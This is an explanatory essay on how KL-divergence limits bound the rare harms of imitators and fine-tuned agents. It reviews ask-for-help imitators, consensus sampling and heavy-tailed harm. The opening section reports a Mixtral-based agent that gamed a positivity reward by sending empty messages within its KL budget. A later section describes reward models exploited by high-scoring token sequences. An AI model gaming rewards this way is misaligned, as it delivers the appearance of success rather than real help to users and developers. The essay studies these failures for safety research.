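No real model performs this ideal reasoning, so they also trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, and its total KL from the base model was capped at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

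The agent learned to send empty messages. The student often replied with nothing, which scored as neutral. Most of the KL came from the first few empty messages, because the base model also predicted empty messages once a conversation contained several.

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event with probability e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, certain. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering the student with silence. If they are right, the agent's KL divergence from human behavior exceeded 10 nats even when its KL divergence from the imitator did not.

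This is a judgment about human conversations rather than a measurement, and a silent teacher is much less severe than a catastrophe. The results also exclude one of the four runs with a 10-nat budget because the agent had learned to earn much less reward. The experiment still supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behavior to which an imitator assigns too much probability.

It also shows why the per-token average can mislead. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the KL per token was lower, but empty messages were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total KL instead.

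### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda obtain the useful direction of KL by changing how the imitator chooses its actions. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible demonstrator models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability.

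In the one-word email example, suppose the imitator can't decide between two models of the demonstrator:

| | tomorrow | soon | never | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | |
| Imitator | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If either model matches the demonstrator, the imitator's own probability of choosing any given word is no higher than the demonstrator's. If one of the models gave the word "never" zero probability, the imitator would write it only when it asked the demonstrator for help and the demonstrator chose that word. With two models, the probability of asking for help equals the total variation distance (TV) between them.

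Let θ be the probability of asking the demonstrator to act at a given step. The total probability of any action, including the times when the demonstrator acts, is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability of that action. Since log(1 + θ) ≤ θ, the log-ratio of these probabilities over a whole episode is at most the sum of θ over its steps, which bounds the reverse KL.

To bound this sum, they first prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

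s = |𝒜| α^(−3) (24/w + 12)

Here |𝒜| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight that the imitator gives to the true demonstrator. The parameter α sets how much weight a model needs to count as plausible, with a smaller α keeping more models. Because the sum of the cubes is finite, the expected sum of the θs over t steps is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3). This leads to their KL bound:

K_rev ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² + ln[1/(1 − α/w)]

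The bound applies when the true demonstrator stays in the plausible set throughout, which happens with probability at least 1 − α/w.

The average KL per step therefore goes to zero, which is an improvement on a fixed ε. But the bound on the total KL keeps growing, and its constants are very large. With two actions, half the prior weight on the true demonstrator, and α = 0.05, the bound is about 122 nats after a single step. A guarantee for a one-in-a-billion event fails at 20.7 nats.

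Their theorem on preserving unlikeliness concerns particular events. Let q be the probability that the imitator causes A while the true demonstrator stays in the plausible set. The proof shows that

P(A) ≥ q e^(−(st²/q)^(1/3))

If P(A) is zero, q must be zero too. As P(A) approaches zero, the upper bound on q also approaches zero, but only about as fast as the inverse cube of ln(1/P(A)). With the same favorable numbers, P(A) would have to be below about 10⁻⁵⁴ to guarantee that q is at most one half after one step.

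A cruder argument gives a tighter bound for short episodes. θ is never more than 1, so each step can at most double the ratio, and q is at most 2ᵗ P(A). For a one-in-a-billion disaster, this bound stays below 1 for 29 steps.

The true demonstrator also has a small chance of dropping out of the plausible set, which adds at most α/w to the probability of harm. To keep this addition below one in a billion, α has to be less than a billionth of w. But s contains a factor of α^(−3), so reducing α by a factor of a billion multiplies s by 10²⁷.

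In practice the imitator may do far better than these bounds. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agency whose clients leave if its restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million demonstrator models, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, it asked for help in an average of about 487 of 32,768 steps, and none of the clients left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the actual sum can't have been much more than 487.

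The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The true demonstrator is one of the models that the imitator considers.
- The environment and the demonstrator react in the same way whoever chose the earlier actions.
- The developers choose α well below w, although they don't know w.
- The demonstrator is always available to answer.

Because α must be smaller than w, the limit on θ³ grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest that training on demonstrator data first could raise w considerably, though not if most of the models behave almost identically.

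This kind of imitator would also let us bound the agent's KL divergence from the demonstrator. If the true demonstrator is in the plausible set, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so an agent within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but where catastrophes are possible, they hesitate to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

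### Other ways to ask or refuse

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) don't use Bayesian inference. They assume instead that if a mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably also safe in similar ones. They prove that even under this assumption, in the worst case an agent either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

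They show that when the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as the number of steps grows, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this approach, with an agent that acts alone only in states close to those it has already asked about. But a limit on the gap is additive, like a TV bound. If the mentor causes a catastrophe once in a billion runs and the gap is 0.001, the agent's rate could still be about one in a thousand.

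An imitator can also refuse to answer instead of asking. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several models into a system that can refuse. With two models, the algorithm picks one at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for that output, divided by their average. If it hasn't accepted anything after R attempts, it gives no answer.

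For every harm event, the probability of harm is at most R times that of the safer model. With R = 10, a one-in-a-billion risk becomes at most one in 100 million, and nobody has to know which model is safer or what counts as harm. The price is refusals. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − TV, where TV is the distance between the two models:

| TV between the models | Chance of refusing after 10 attempts |
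|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% |

As outputs get longer, the TV between two different models tends towards 1, so the algorithm stays safe but rarely answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The method also doesn't help if both models are dangerous, because their shared risk counts as agreement.

### Harm with no upper limit

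So far, we have treated harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. But some disasters are far worse than others, and the worst tend to be the rarest. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that people may have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing something, so a safety guarantee shouldn't assume a maximum loss.

Let h(x) be the harm from output x, with no upper limit. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality states that for any λ above zero,

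E_Q[h] ≤ (K_rev + ln E_P[e^(λh)]) / λ

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the demonstrator's and the imitator's outputs. To prove it, we reweight P by e^(λh) and rescale it to a probability distribution. The KL from Q to this new distribution is K_rev − λE_Q[h] + ln E_P[e^(λh)]. KL is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality.

The rare-event bound is a special case. If h is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest, and λ is ln(1/P(A)), then E_P[e^(λh)] is 2 − P(A), which is slightly less than 2.

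If the demonstrator's harm follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ gives

E_Q[h] ≤ E_P[h] + σ√(2K_rev)

If the standard deviation is $10,000 and the reverse KL is 0.02 nats, the imitator's average loss can exceed the demonstrator's by at most $2,000. For any harm between 0 and 1, the same formula holds with σ = ½ and becomes Pinsker's inequality.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses this approach to bound how much training can raise a model's average reward. If the reward's distribution has somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. The same mathematics applies if we measure harm instead of reward.

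The inequality gives no finite bound when the demonstrator's harm has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of harm above x falls more slowly than any exponential. E_P[e^(λh)] is then infinite for every λ above zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an average as high as we like and a KL from the first as close to zero as we like. No other argument based on KL alone can therefore bound the average harm.

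Suppose the demonstrator's loss exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, which makes the average loss 2. The imitator makes losses above some threshold more likely but keeps their probabilities in the same proportion to one another.

| Threshold | Demonstrator exceeds it | Imitator exceeds it | K_rev (nats) | Imitator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 | 0.061 | 102 |
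| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.00005 | 0.00084 | 102 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0000005 | 0.000011 | 102 |

The KL falls towards zero, but the average loss stays about 50 times the demonstrator's. Forward KL constrains the average loss even less. An imitator can have a tiny forward KL and an arbitrarily large average loss, even when the demonstrator's losses have light tails, because it can occasionally do something extremely harmful that the demonstrator never does.

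Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with errors in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. They proved a version of the result for language models, in which an agent can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, without being any more useful than that model. They also tested two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed on text from a chat model, though one test with random tokens was ambiguous.

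Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. An agent that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats from the chat model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two reward models, although the search couldn't cover every sequence. It is no evidence about the tail of real harm. They point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and that capping a trading agent's reward would leave it with no incentive to avoid huge losses.

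If no output is more than eᵏ times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, the imitator's expected harm is at most eᵏ times the demonstrator's, even when losses are heavy-tailed. A small KL does not guarantee such a limit on the ratio. In the table above, the ratio for losses beyond the threshold grows from 500,000 to 5 billion as the KL shrinks.
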